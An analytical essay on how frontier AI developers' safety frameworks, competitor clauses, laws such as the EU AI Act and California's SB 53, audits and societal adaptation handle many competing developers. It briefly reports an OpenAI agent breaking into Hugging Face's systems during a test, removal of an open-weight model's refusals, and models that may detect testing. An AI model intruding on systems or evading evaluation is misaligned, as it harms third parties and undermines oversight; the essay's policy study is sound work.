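The order of adoption may not explain the scores, however. Google DeepMind was third and scores below two later adopters, G42 and Meta. The early adopters have also had longer to revise their policies, and the study graded the 2025 versions, not the originals. G42's score of 24% calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework.

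Latecomers have also had ideas worth copying. Companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as the frontier scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. NVIDIA, for instance, promises regular safety drills, and G42 promises a yearly external audit. OpenAI says its five conditions for choosing threats were partly inspired by Meta's framework. Such promises may be easier to make for companies whose models are far from any threshold, since they are less likely to have to act on them.

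Established companies can weaken their frameworks too. xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. xAI then released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version in August contained no specific capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's third version, from September 2025, replaced some measurable definitions with vaguer ones and for the first time let the company compare its models' risks with those of competitors' models. Neither company gave a clear reason, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or just wanted fewer constraints.

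### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Anthropic did explain its change, which was much larger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without protections that kept the risk acceptable. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

Version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic makes this distinction because total risk depends on many developers. It argues that if one careful company stopped development while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely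 enough to prepare for.

The research institute RAND has defined five levels of protection for model weights, the fourth of which is meant to resist theft by hackers working for a state. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, note that Anthropic used to present this fourth level as its own future standard. It now appears only among the recommendations for the industry. RAND says the fifth level is currently impossible, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

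Anthropic's remaining unconditional promises are more modest. It will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish Risk Reports and maintain a public list of nonbinding safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. By April, Anthropic (2026) had met two of these goals. It had completed an internal report on data retention and launched a set of ambitious security research projects, though launching projects is easier than securing the model weights.

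Four smaller revisions followed, some strengthening Anthropic's commitments and others weakening them. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. In July, with version 3.4, it stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

### Three promises about competitors

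An appendix to the policy describes three scenarios in which competitors' behaviour would commit Anthropic to do more. The first two concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
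|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| General upleveling | One competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

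Suppose first that Anthropic has a highly capable model and wants to know whether it is in the lead. If it has a 90% chance of finding clear evidence that any given rival is far behind, its chance of finding that evidence for every rival is 73% with three rivals and 21% with fifteen. The real evidence would be patchy, because Anthropic can see competitors' released models and benchmark scores but not what they are training or using internally. The policy also leaves "soon" undefined. If it means six months, many of the followers that publish open weights could count as competitors.

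The promise also expires when a rival catches up. In the earlier example, a follower needs at least 2 months and 12 on average. The first of three followers would arrive after 5.3 months on average, and the first of fifteen after 2.7. With fifteen followers instead of three, Anthropic would have about half as long to make its model safe before the promise expired.

In the second scenario, one careless competitor releases Anthropic from its promise. If each relevant rival independently has an 80% chance of having strong protections that it can demonstrate, the chance that all of them do is 51% with three rivals and 3.5% with fifteen. A company that publishes nothing about its safeguards would fail this test even if they were excellent. Judging by the grades, publishing a framework would not be enough either.

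Only rivals with highly capable models count, so fifteen may be too high a number for the near future. Three to five companies are at the frontier by public measures. But if followers continue to trail by a few months, more rivals will count soon after the first highly capable model appears.

The third scenario works better with more competitors, because Anthropic needs only one good example. If each rival has a 10% chance in a given year of developing and revealing a better protection, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three rivals and 79% with fifteen. Shared safety research has the same advantage. However, copying the best rival does not reduce the risk from the worst one. The promise also covers only protections that cost Anthropic no more than they cost the competitor.

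As competitors multiply, the two promises to delay therefore become less likely to apply, and the promise to copy becomes more likely to apply. A fourth situation also becomes more likely, where several rivals are close behind and only some are careful. Anthropic's promises don't require it to delay in that case. The company says it would still strongly consider a pause, but its leaders at the time would decide.

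### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI sets strict requirements but reserves the right to loosen them if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared in April 2025. The framework containing the clause is still in use. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks.

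When Google DeepMind decides whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release, one factor it considers is which abilities and protections other public models have. If similar models have few protections, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Its clause on competitors includes no promise like OpenAI's to announce an adjustment, so outsiders might never learn how much a competitor's weak protections had influenced a decision.

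Google DeepMind's clause is better designed in one respect. For models that can automate AI research, it does not list other companies' models among the considerations for safeguards. The company worries about misalignment as well as misuse with these models, and competitors' weak safeguards don't make an accident at Google less likely. For security against theft, though, Google DeepMind may match what others do in both cases.

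A company can be right that its own release adds little risk, but the argument is misleading when applied to all companies together. Suppose 85 attacks succeed each year through one unguarded model, and five careful companies each stop 3 attackers who would not look for another model. If one of the five drops its safeguards, successful attacks rise from 85 to 88, or by 3.5%. If all five do so for the same reason, attacks rise to 100, or by 18%. OpenAI's check on overall risk should catch this if the company considers what others will do next, but not if it counts only the 3 attacks it would add itself.

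More developers also make it more likely that one of them will give the others a reason to loosen their safeguards. This may already have happened in hacking, where GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro look like the kind of release that OpenAI's clause describes, although OpenAI would decide for itself whether they qualify.

Stelling and colleagues warn that standards which depend on competitors could fall together over time. So far, there is little public sign of this in the protections themselves. Anthropic kept its classifiers and access limits after GLM-5.3 came out, and in December it went further by banning research into breaking encryption. This evidence covers only a few months, when the leading companies still had abilities that no open-weight model could match.

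### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that it did, and that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. When a critic complained that the first version did not make clear when the company would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear. Hubinger has since explained that he meant only what the conditions were at the time, and was not guaranteeing that they would never change.

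Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, which from the start included an exception based on what competitors did. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version in 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another frontier developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have had to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

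Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded, but changing it still matters. Under the old exception, Anthropic could relax its own protections only if a competitor was passing a threshold or about to. Now, as thezvi points out, Anthropic can be the first to pass one without the protections it once thought necessary. Thezvi also fears that other companies will be less willing to make sacrifices for safety now that the company best known for making them has given up its main commitment. Even so, thezvi prefers an open change to a promise broken on the day of a release.

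Anthropic credits the ASL-3 requirements in its old policy with pushing it to develop its classifiers. The prospect of a blocked launch gave many teams a reason to cooperate, and a list of non-binding goals may motivate them less.

### Would a lone pause help?

Anthropic's defence is strongest when there are many competitors. Suppose every developer has a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year. If one company pauses and three rivals continue, the chance of at least one serious accident falls by about a quarter, from 7.8% to 5.9%. With fifteen rivals, it falls by about a twentieth, from 27.6% to 26.1%.

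The pause could also backfire. With three rivals, the benefit would disappear if each became a third more dangerous, going from 2% to 2.7%. With fifteen, an increase to just over 2.1% would be enough. Rivals might take that much more risk if the pause gave them a better chance of winning, or if they could no longer draw on a careful competitor's safety research. They might instead slow down, as happens in some race models when a company can credibly commit to caution.

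Williams and Freund first disliked the new policy but later came to view it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. They prefer dropping it openly, partly because relying on the exception would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. The old policy created a similar temptation, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. Risk Reports at least let Anthropic call a model dangerous without having to stop work on it.

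But Anthropic has used the argument against pausing alone to justify more than it supports. The argument is no reason to avoid binding promises that would hardly slow the company down. Williams and Freund suggest two: a minimum level of spending or staffing for the safety goals, and board approval for every model above a certain level of ability. The argument also doesn't rule out every lone pause, because a company that is well ahead can stop for a while without letting a less careful one take the lead. The first scenario in the appendix allows for this, but only for models that can automate AI research.

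Both sides agree that no company can solve the problem by writing a better policy for itself. Anthropic says the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

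## Laws, audits and agreements that cover many developers

A law can bind many developers at once, so none has to wait for its rivals to be careful first. Lawmakers must choose which developers to cover, what to require, who checks compliance, and what to do about developers the law can't reach.

### Which developers a law covers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan unveiled in July 2026, also starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

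| Rule | Who has the main duties | Who escapes them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering a model above 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU | Developers of dangerous models that needed less compute |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP with over $500 million in annual revenue | Followers with small sales |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Followers that catch up cheaply, and rich laboratories that sell nothing |
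| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Almost everyone except the leaders |

Revenue tests spare small companies paperwork, but revenue is a poor indicator of danger, because a developer behind the frontier can give its model away and earn almost nothing from it.

Fixed compute thresholds also become less effective as better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute halved every nine months, as it did in image recognition, a developer could in two years match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP using about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below both American thresholds. A year later, it would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also below the EU threshold.

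Officials could lower the compute thresholds to keep up. Kumar and Manning note that the EU can move its threshold in either direction, while the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise theirs. Raising a threshold would keep the number of regulated companies manageable, as a relative threshold does, but it would also release companies behind the frontier from the rules just as they reached abilities that had worried officials a few years before. A better design would use compute to decide who must take a first test, and use the result to decide who has further duties. The AI Act partly allows this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

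### Foreign developers and companies that modify models

The AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, even free of charge. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, is on Epoch AI's list of developers above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law can in principle cover it. The Act doesn't apply to a model that a company trains and offers only in China. The American thresholds are ten times higher, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows which of their models exceed them.

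All three laws are also meant to cover companies that build on someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act instead add the compute used for the modification to the compute used for the original. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the second company has a model above the threshold.

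These rules cover a company that makes a model much more capable, but making a model more dangerous without making it more capable takes far less compute. Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, using far too little compute to count under the European rule. Under the American wording, someone who did the same to a model already above 10²⁶ FLOP might count as a frontier developer, but would have too little revenue for the main duties to apply.

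### What the EU can enforce

Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test their models (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order changes, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

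The maximum fine is €3 billion for a company with €100 billion in annual turnover, and €15 million, or 30% of turnover, for one with €50 million. A fine can therefore hurt small developers as well as large ones, but a Chinese company with no European office or paying customers could ignore it.

The AI Act lets developers release a model without prior approval and answer to the Commission afterwards. This suits hosted models, which the Commission can have withdrawn, but the Commission can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

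The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened at that stage. In July, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in which OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it was.

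### California's first year

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can now enforce commitments that companies could previously drop at will. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

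The law doesn't set a minimum standard for the framework, so a company with a vague framework has little to violate. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025 were vague.

California legislators weakened the bill before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, kept the internal risk summaries confidential, and required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause actual harm. For example, loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control.

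Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the law has changed the companies' behaviour, because the incident reports and internal summaries go to the state's emergency office, whose first public overview is not due until January 2027. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that companies must file summaries every quarter even if nothing has changed, and warns that the reports could become a formality unless the office analyses them and shares what it learns.

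The clearest result of the California law so far is that other states have imitated it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with similar laws in New York and Illinois, and argues that mandatory transparency is the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that because companies hold most of the expertise, the state should let them design their protections and then check their claims. The evidence such laws produce is useful only if someone has the time and skill to question it, and they say California still has to strengthen its ability to check companies' claims and decide how to sort incident reports.

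### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines followed in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

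Hiring an auditor is a small step. Stan notes that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

If an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own standards, a company with low standards can pass easily. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by having the government set minimum requirements for safety frameworks before auditors check compliance. It also bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, apart from the auditor's fee.

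For the very largest developers, the bill would add a second kind of checker, a government-licensed verification organisation. The verifier would have access to unredacted records at any time and would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would have to tell the Commerce Secretary about any imminent danger within 72 hours. The developer would still choose and pay the verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the government would revoke the licence of any verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

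The accord covers most of the companies likely to reach a new ability first. It doesn't cover Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model in December, or any of the Chinese developers whose open-weight models have come closest to the frontier.

### What the bills in Congress would do

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most capable models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). The government could also block an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the senators had published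 no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

| Proposal | Main check | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft | Proof of reasonable care, and tests by government auditors | Government can block a release, subject to the courts |
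| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Tests by the Department of Energy | No release unless the developer complies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut their models down | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Sanders bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Permanent ban on superintelligence |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes closest to requiring approval before release. It would cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP and expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill's ban on release applies to developers that don't comply with the programme. Reason (2025) describes the bill as requiring government approval, but compliance could mean only taking part in the tests, so a developer that did so and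 got a bad result might still be free to release its model.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would also set up testing before release. Microsoft wants such testing to be compulsory, at least for models that define the frontier. Its paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that the risks of these models are the least understood, and that government expertise and sensitive data are especially useful for judging them. Microsoft's proposal would probably have covered Claude Mythos 5 in June. It might not have covered Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, because Kimi's abilities were no longer new by then. But of the two releases, only Kimi's was irreversible, so a pre-release testing rule should also cover open-weight models well behind the frontier.

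The FRONTIER Act lets developers release models without asking permission. If the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, a provisional order can restrict a model for 45 days and a final order can restrict it for another 90. Renewal requires a new finding. Together the orders last 135 days, close to the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. They could therefore give defenders a useful head start if officials acted before a developer published the weights.

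The government can already stop a hosted model, but only in a crude way. In June, the Commerce Department cited a jailbreak when it ordered Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national used Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all its customers to comply, and that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to justify an emergency order at a hearing, and a court could review the order.

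Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which would limit government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). At the other extreme, Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently.

None of these bills had become law by early December, and President Trump had suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. A new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills.

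#### How a bill could let protections slip

A legal definition can have the same weakness as the competitor clauses in company frameworks. The FRONTIER Act counts a model's help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that once one open-weight model gives such help, the same help from any later model no longer counts. Another clause weakens this argument, because it excludes information only if people can find it in a source other than a foundation model. Congress could remove the ambiguity by applying that wording to the whole definition. Competitors' releases would then never lower the standard, just as they don't lower OpenAI's threshold, which is fixed by comparison with the tools of 2021.

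#### Federal law and state law

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. An earlier draft by the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden more state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI welcomed the new version's narrower wording and stronger audits.

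A single national rule is easier for a growing number of developers to follow than several state ones. But if Congress replaced the state laws with a weak federal law, or failed to fund its enforcement, the country would have less oversight than it has now.

### How many models can evaluators test?

A requirement to test models before release works only if the testing agency has enough staff to run the tests. Agencies seldom say how many staff-weeks an evaluation takes, but the dates of their reports give some idea. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about 20 days after the model's weights came out.

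Suppose a full evaluation takes three weeks and needs ten people for each of three dangers: biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. That makes 90 staff-weeks per model. Suppose also that each tester works 45 weeks a year and costs $300,000 a year. The team sizes are a guess, and doubling them would double every figure in the table.

| Models a year | Staff-weeks | Testers needed | Cost of testers |
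|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 450 | 10 | $3 million |
| 15 | 1,350 | 30 | $9 million |
| 50 | 4,500 | 100 | $30 million |

The first row is misleading because ten testers would need nine weeks for each model. To finish in three weeks, the agency needs 30 testers, even if it tests only five models a year. Those 30 could test 15 models a year if the models arrived at even intervals, but they don't. If they arrived at random, two or more would arrive in about a fifth of three-week periods, and at least one would have to wait. With 50 models a year and 100 testers, the agency could test three models at a time, but four or more would arrive in about a third of those periods.

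Finding a hundred skilled testers would be harder than paying them. The Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. A hundred testers would cost less than $100 million a year, which leaves money for computing. But the companies being tested also want to hire people who can bring out a new model's worst behavior.

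A quick first test would reduce the work. If each of 50 models got a three-week check by one person, and only the ten most worrying went on to a full evaluation, the agency would need 1,050 staff-weeks (about 23 testers) instead of 4,500. But a quick test could miss a dangerous capability, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested or becomes dangerous only after someone retrains it.

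Countries can also share the work. Microsoft proposes common standards for evaluations so that governments can accept each other's results. If five countries each tested the same 15 models, they would need 75 evaluations, but only 15 if they accepted each other's tests. Private verifiers would add capacity, and developers would pay for it, so funding would grow with the number of developers, though the supply of experts might not.

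### What reaches developers who sign nothing

#### Checks by cloud and hosting companies

A developer that ignores regulators still needs chips, and many developers rent them from cloud companies. Microsoft suggests that these companies identify any customer who wants enough computing power to train a frontier model, find out who really controls that customer, and watch for signs of misuse. A Senate bill in the previous Congress had already proposed a single office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

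Such checks would work well for large training runs. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 32,000 of them 90 days. A cloud company would almost certainly notice a customer that large. But removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost only $4,400, enough to rent eight chips for about nine days at $2.50 an hour each, and a job that small looks like thousands of others. The checks also don't cover companies that own their data centres, and a developer can avoid them by moving to a cloud company in a country that doesn't require them.

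Companies that run open-weight models for customers are a more promising place to intervene. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company. A host can add a misuse classifier even if the model's developer did not. When Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, none of the companies hosting the model blocked it. Attackers currently need only an account with a host. A law could require hosts to screen for the most dangerous requests once a model passes a certain level of ability. Determined attackers would rent chips and run the model themselves, but the law would stop some of the less determined ones.

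#### Sharing information between developers

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This helps most against attackers who move from one company's models to another's. If six companies each ban an attacker after 50 blocked requests, the attacker gets 300 tries when the companies don't share bans, but only 50 when they share them immediately.

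When companies agree to share bans, a banned attacker can still start again at any company outside the agreement, or try an open-weight model as many times as they like. Sharing bans can also harm innocent users, because one company's mistake could lead six companies to block a chemist. Companies should therefore share the evidence for a ban and let each other check it.

Microsoft recommends keeping voluntary sharing of near misses and warning signs separate from mandatory reporting of serious incidents, because companies will admit less if every admission can lead to a penalty. Hugging Face spent five days in public view without knowing whose agent had attacked it. A secure channel between developers, hosts and the government might have helped the company find out sooner.

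#### Procurement

Governments can refuse to buy from developers that don't accept audits. Governments are large customers, and their contractors often have to follow the same rules, so a procurement rule can affect a company that no safety law covers. Such a rule also doesn't require a new regulator. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set such rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

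A developer that doesn't want government business loses nothing by ignoring the rule. Australia, for instance, banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025. The ban protected government data but did not affect what DeepSeek released or who else could download it.

#### China

China already has a form of approval before release for generative AI. Since 2023, companies that offer it to the Chinese public have had to register their services with the authorities and, in many cases, pass a security assessment first. But much of this process concerns forbidden political content, and because it applies to public services in China, it doesn't clearly cover weights that a company publishes for people abroad.

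In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance in China. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour. These commitments resemble the Western ones made in Seoul, and outsiders have as little power to enforce them.

Agreements between governments have been broad or narrow. China joined the United States, the EU and others in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised the risks of frontier AI but required nothing specific. A year later, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. More recently, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are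 binding, and names no Chinese signatories.

An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could achieve much more, because the companies at the frontier are all American and most of the strongest open-weight followers are Chinese. It could cover most of the developers that matter, and only the two governments would have to sign, however many developers each country had.

The two governments would still need a reason to agree and a way to check compliance. China gains users and influence from open-weight models, and may see limits on them as an attempt to protect American companies. But criminals can also use those models to attack China's hospitals, banks and power stations. A modest agreement might start with shared tests of whether models can help people make biological weapons, and a direct line for reporting escaped agents, since neither country gains from an epidemic or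 an accident. Inspectors could detect the largest training runs from the chips and electricity they use, but probably not the cheaper training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

### Burden, entrenchment and careless developers

Small companies complain that audits and reports have fixed costs. A $2 million audit would take 4% of annual revenue at a company with $50 million in revenue and 0.04% at one with $5 billion. The usual response is to exempt small companies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defended the Great American AI Act on these grounds, because it would have limited reporting requirements to frontier developers and replaced a California law on training data that applies to developers of every size.

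That reply works for the many start-ups that build harmless products. It fails for small companies with dangerous models, which become more common as costs fall. A state could instead pay for the first test and give small developers a standard framework to adopt. A developer's duties would then depend on how dangerous its model is, and smaller developers would pay less to meet them.

Leading companies could also shape the rules to keep competitors out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all published or circulated proposals in 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. This suggests that the companies have influence, though so far they seem to have used it more to keep the rules light than to burden newcomers. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the richest developers,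 so it is poorly suited to protecting them from competition. Requiring every developer to get a licence before training a model would protect them much more, especially if they helped set the licence's requirements.

The most serious objection to rules when there are many developers is that they bind only the careful ones. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 2% yearly chance of a serious accident. If audits halve that chance for the six that signed the White House accord, the chance of at least one serious accident in a year falls from 33% to 29%. If audits did the same for all 20, it would fall to 18%. The benefit could be even smaller for misuse, because an attacker can use a model from any of the other 14 developers.

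This is more a reason to widen the rules than to have none. A law also binds companies that aren't careful, as long as they have customers, staff or property where it applies. xAI released Grok 4 without the model card its own framework called for. Under SB 53, a large developer that did the same could face a penalty.

Audits can also lead careful companies to take more care. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protections applies only if every relevant competitor can show that its own are strong. If published audits raised each of three rivals' chances of showing this from 80% to 95%, the chance that all three could do so would rise from 51% to 86%. A law that covered only American frontier developers would therefore reduce the risk of accidents at those companies and make it harder for the leaders to use each other as an excuse. It would delay misuse only until a developer outside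 the law published a model with the same abilities.

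## Preparing society for capabilities that will spread

When a dangerous capability is bound to reach attackers through one developer or another, people can still reduce the harm by preparing for it. This adaptation works against every model, including those from developers that no law covers. But protecting a hospital or building a vaccine factory can take longer than a trailing developer needs to catch up.

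### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation by where it interrupts the chain of events leading to harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive to attempt, either by keeping a necessary resource out of reach or by making punishment likely. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Remedy limits the damage if it does.

A criminal gang might use an AI model to break into a hospital's network, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. The locked records would be the initial harm, and the impact would be that patients go without care. Such attacks are already common without much help from AI. American health organisations reported 804 large breaches in 2025, affecting more than 140 million people (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*). The times in the table are rough estimates.

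| Kind | What to do | Who must act | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Trace and prosecute attackers | Police and foreign governments | Months for a case, years for an international agreement |
| Defence | Install patches, require a second proof of identity at login, cut old devices off from the main network | Software makers, hospital IT staff, security companies | Weeks to months |
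| Defence | Replace devices that nobody can patch | Hospital managers and whoever pays for equipment | Years |
| Remedy | Keep offline copies of records, practise working on paper, buy spare equipment, agree to share patients | Hospital managers, nearby hospitals, local government | Weeks for a drill, months for equipment |

Hospitals can't always install patches, because some machines have to run day and night and others are no longer supported by their makers. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that more than 150 organisations joined in August 2026, recommends other protections in those cases. Anthropic similarly advises organisations to keep full logs and require extra login checks, since these help even when a patch is late.

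The effects of the three kinds of adaptation multiply. Suppose gangs attempt 100 attacks a year on a group of hospitals, one in ten succeeds, and each success disrupts care for 20 days. That adds up to 200 days of disruption a year. If police work cuts the attempts to 80, better defence halves the success rate, and good backups cut each disruption to 5 days, the total falls to 20 days. If new open-weight models then tripled the number of attempts, the total would rise to 60 days, still less than a third of the original total.

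### The adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps. Society first identifies and assesses a risk, then finds and compares possible responses, and finally carries out the best ones and measures whether they work. The measurements show what risk remains, and the cycle starts again. They call a society resilient if it carries out this cycle well.

For the hospital, the cycle might begin when a government institute tests a new model and finds that it can take over a simulated network. Records of large training runs can give earlier warning because they show where new abilities are likely to appear. Later evidence comes from how people use the model and from reports of actual attacks. A health agency would then compare ways to spend a given sum, such as on staff to patch software, spare equipment or drills, and hospitals would carry out the choice.

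The United States is testing that last step in South Carolina. Project Lifeline 250, which the national cyber director launched on 26 October 2026, connects rural hospitals with companies such as Microsoft and Cisco that provide free services for six months. The companies help defend networks, supply backup devices so that hospitals can continue critical care after an attack, and find and replace risky old equipment. Starks notes that officials haven't said what happens after the six months. The hospitals will still need people to maintain their defences, and other states will learn little unless somebody measures the results.

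Knowing what to do is often not enough. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues blame such delays on poor shared understanding, institutions without the staff or money to act, and weak coordination between countries. All three apply to hospitals, where the managers who would pay for security may never have heard of the AI model that makes it urgent.

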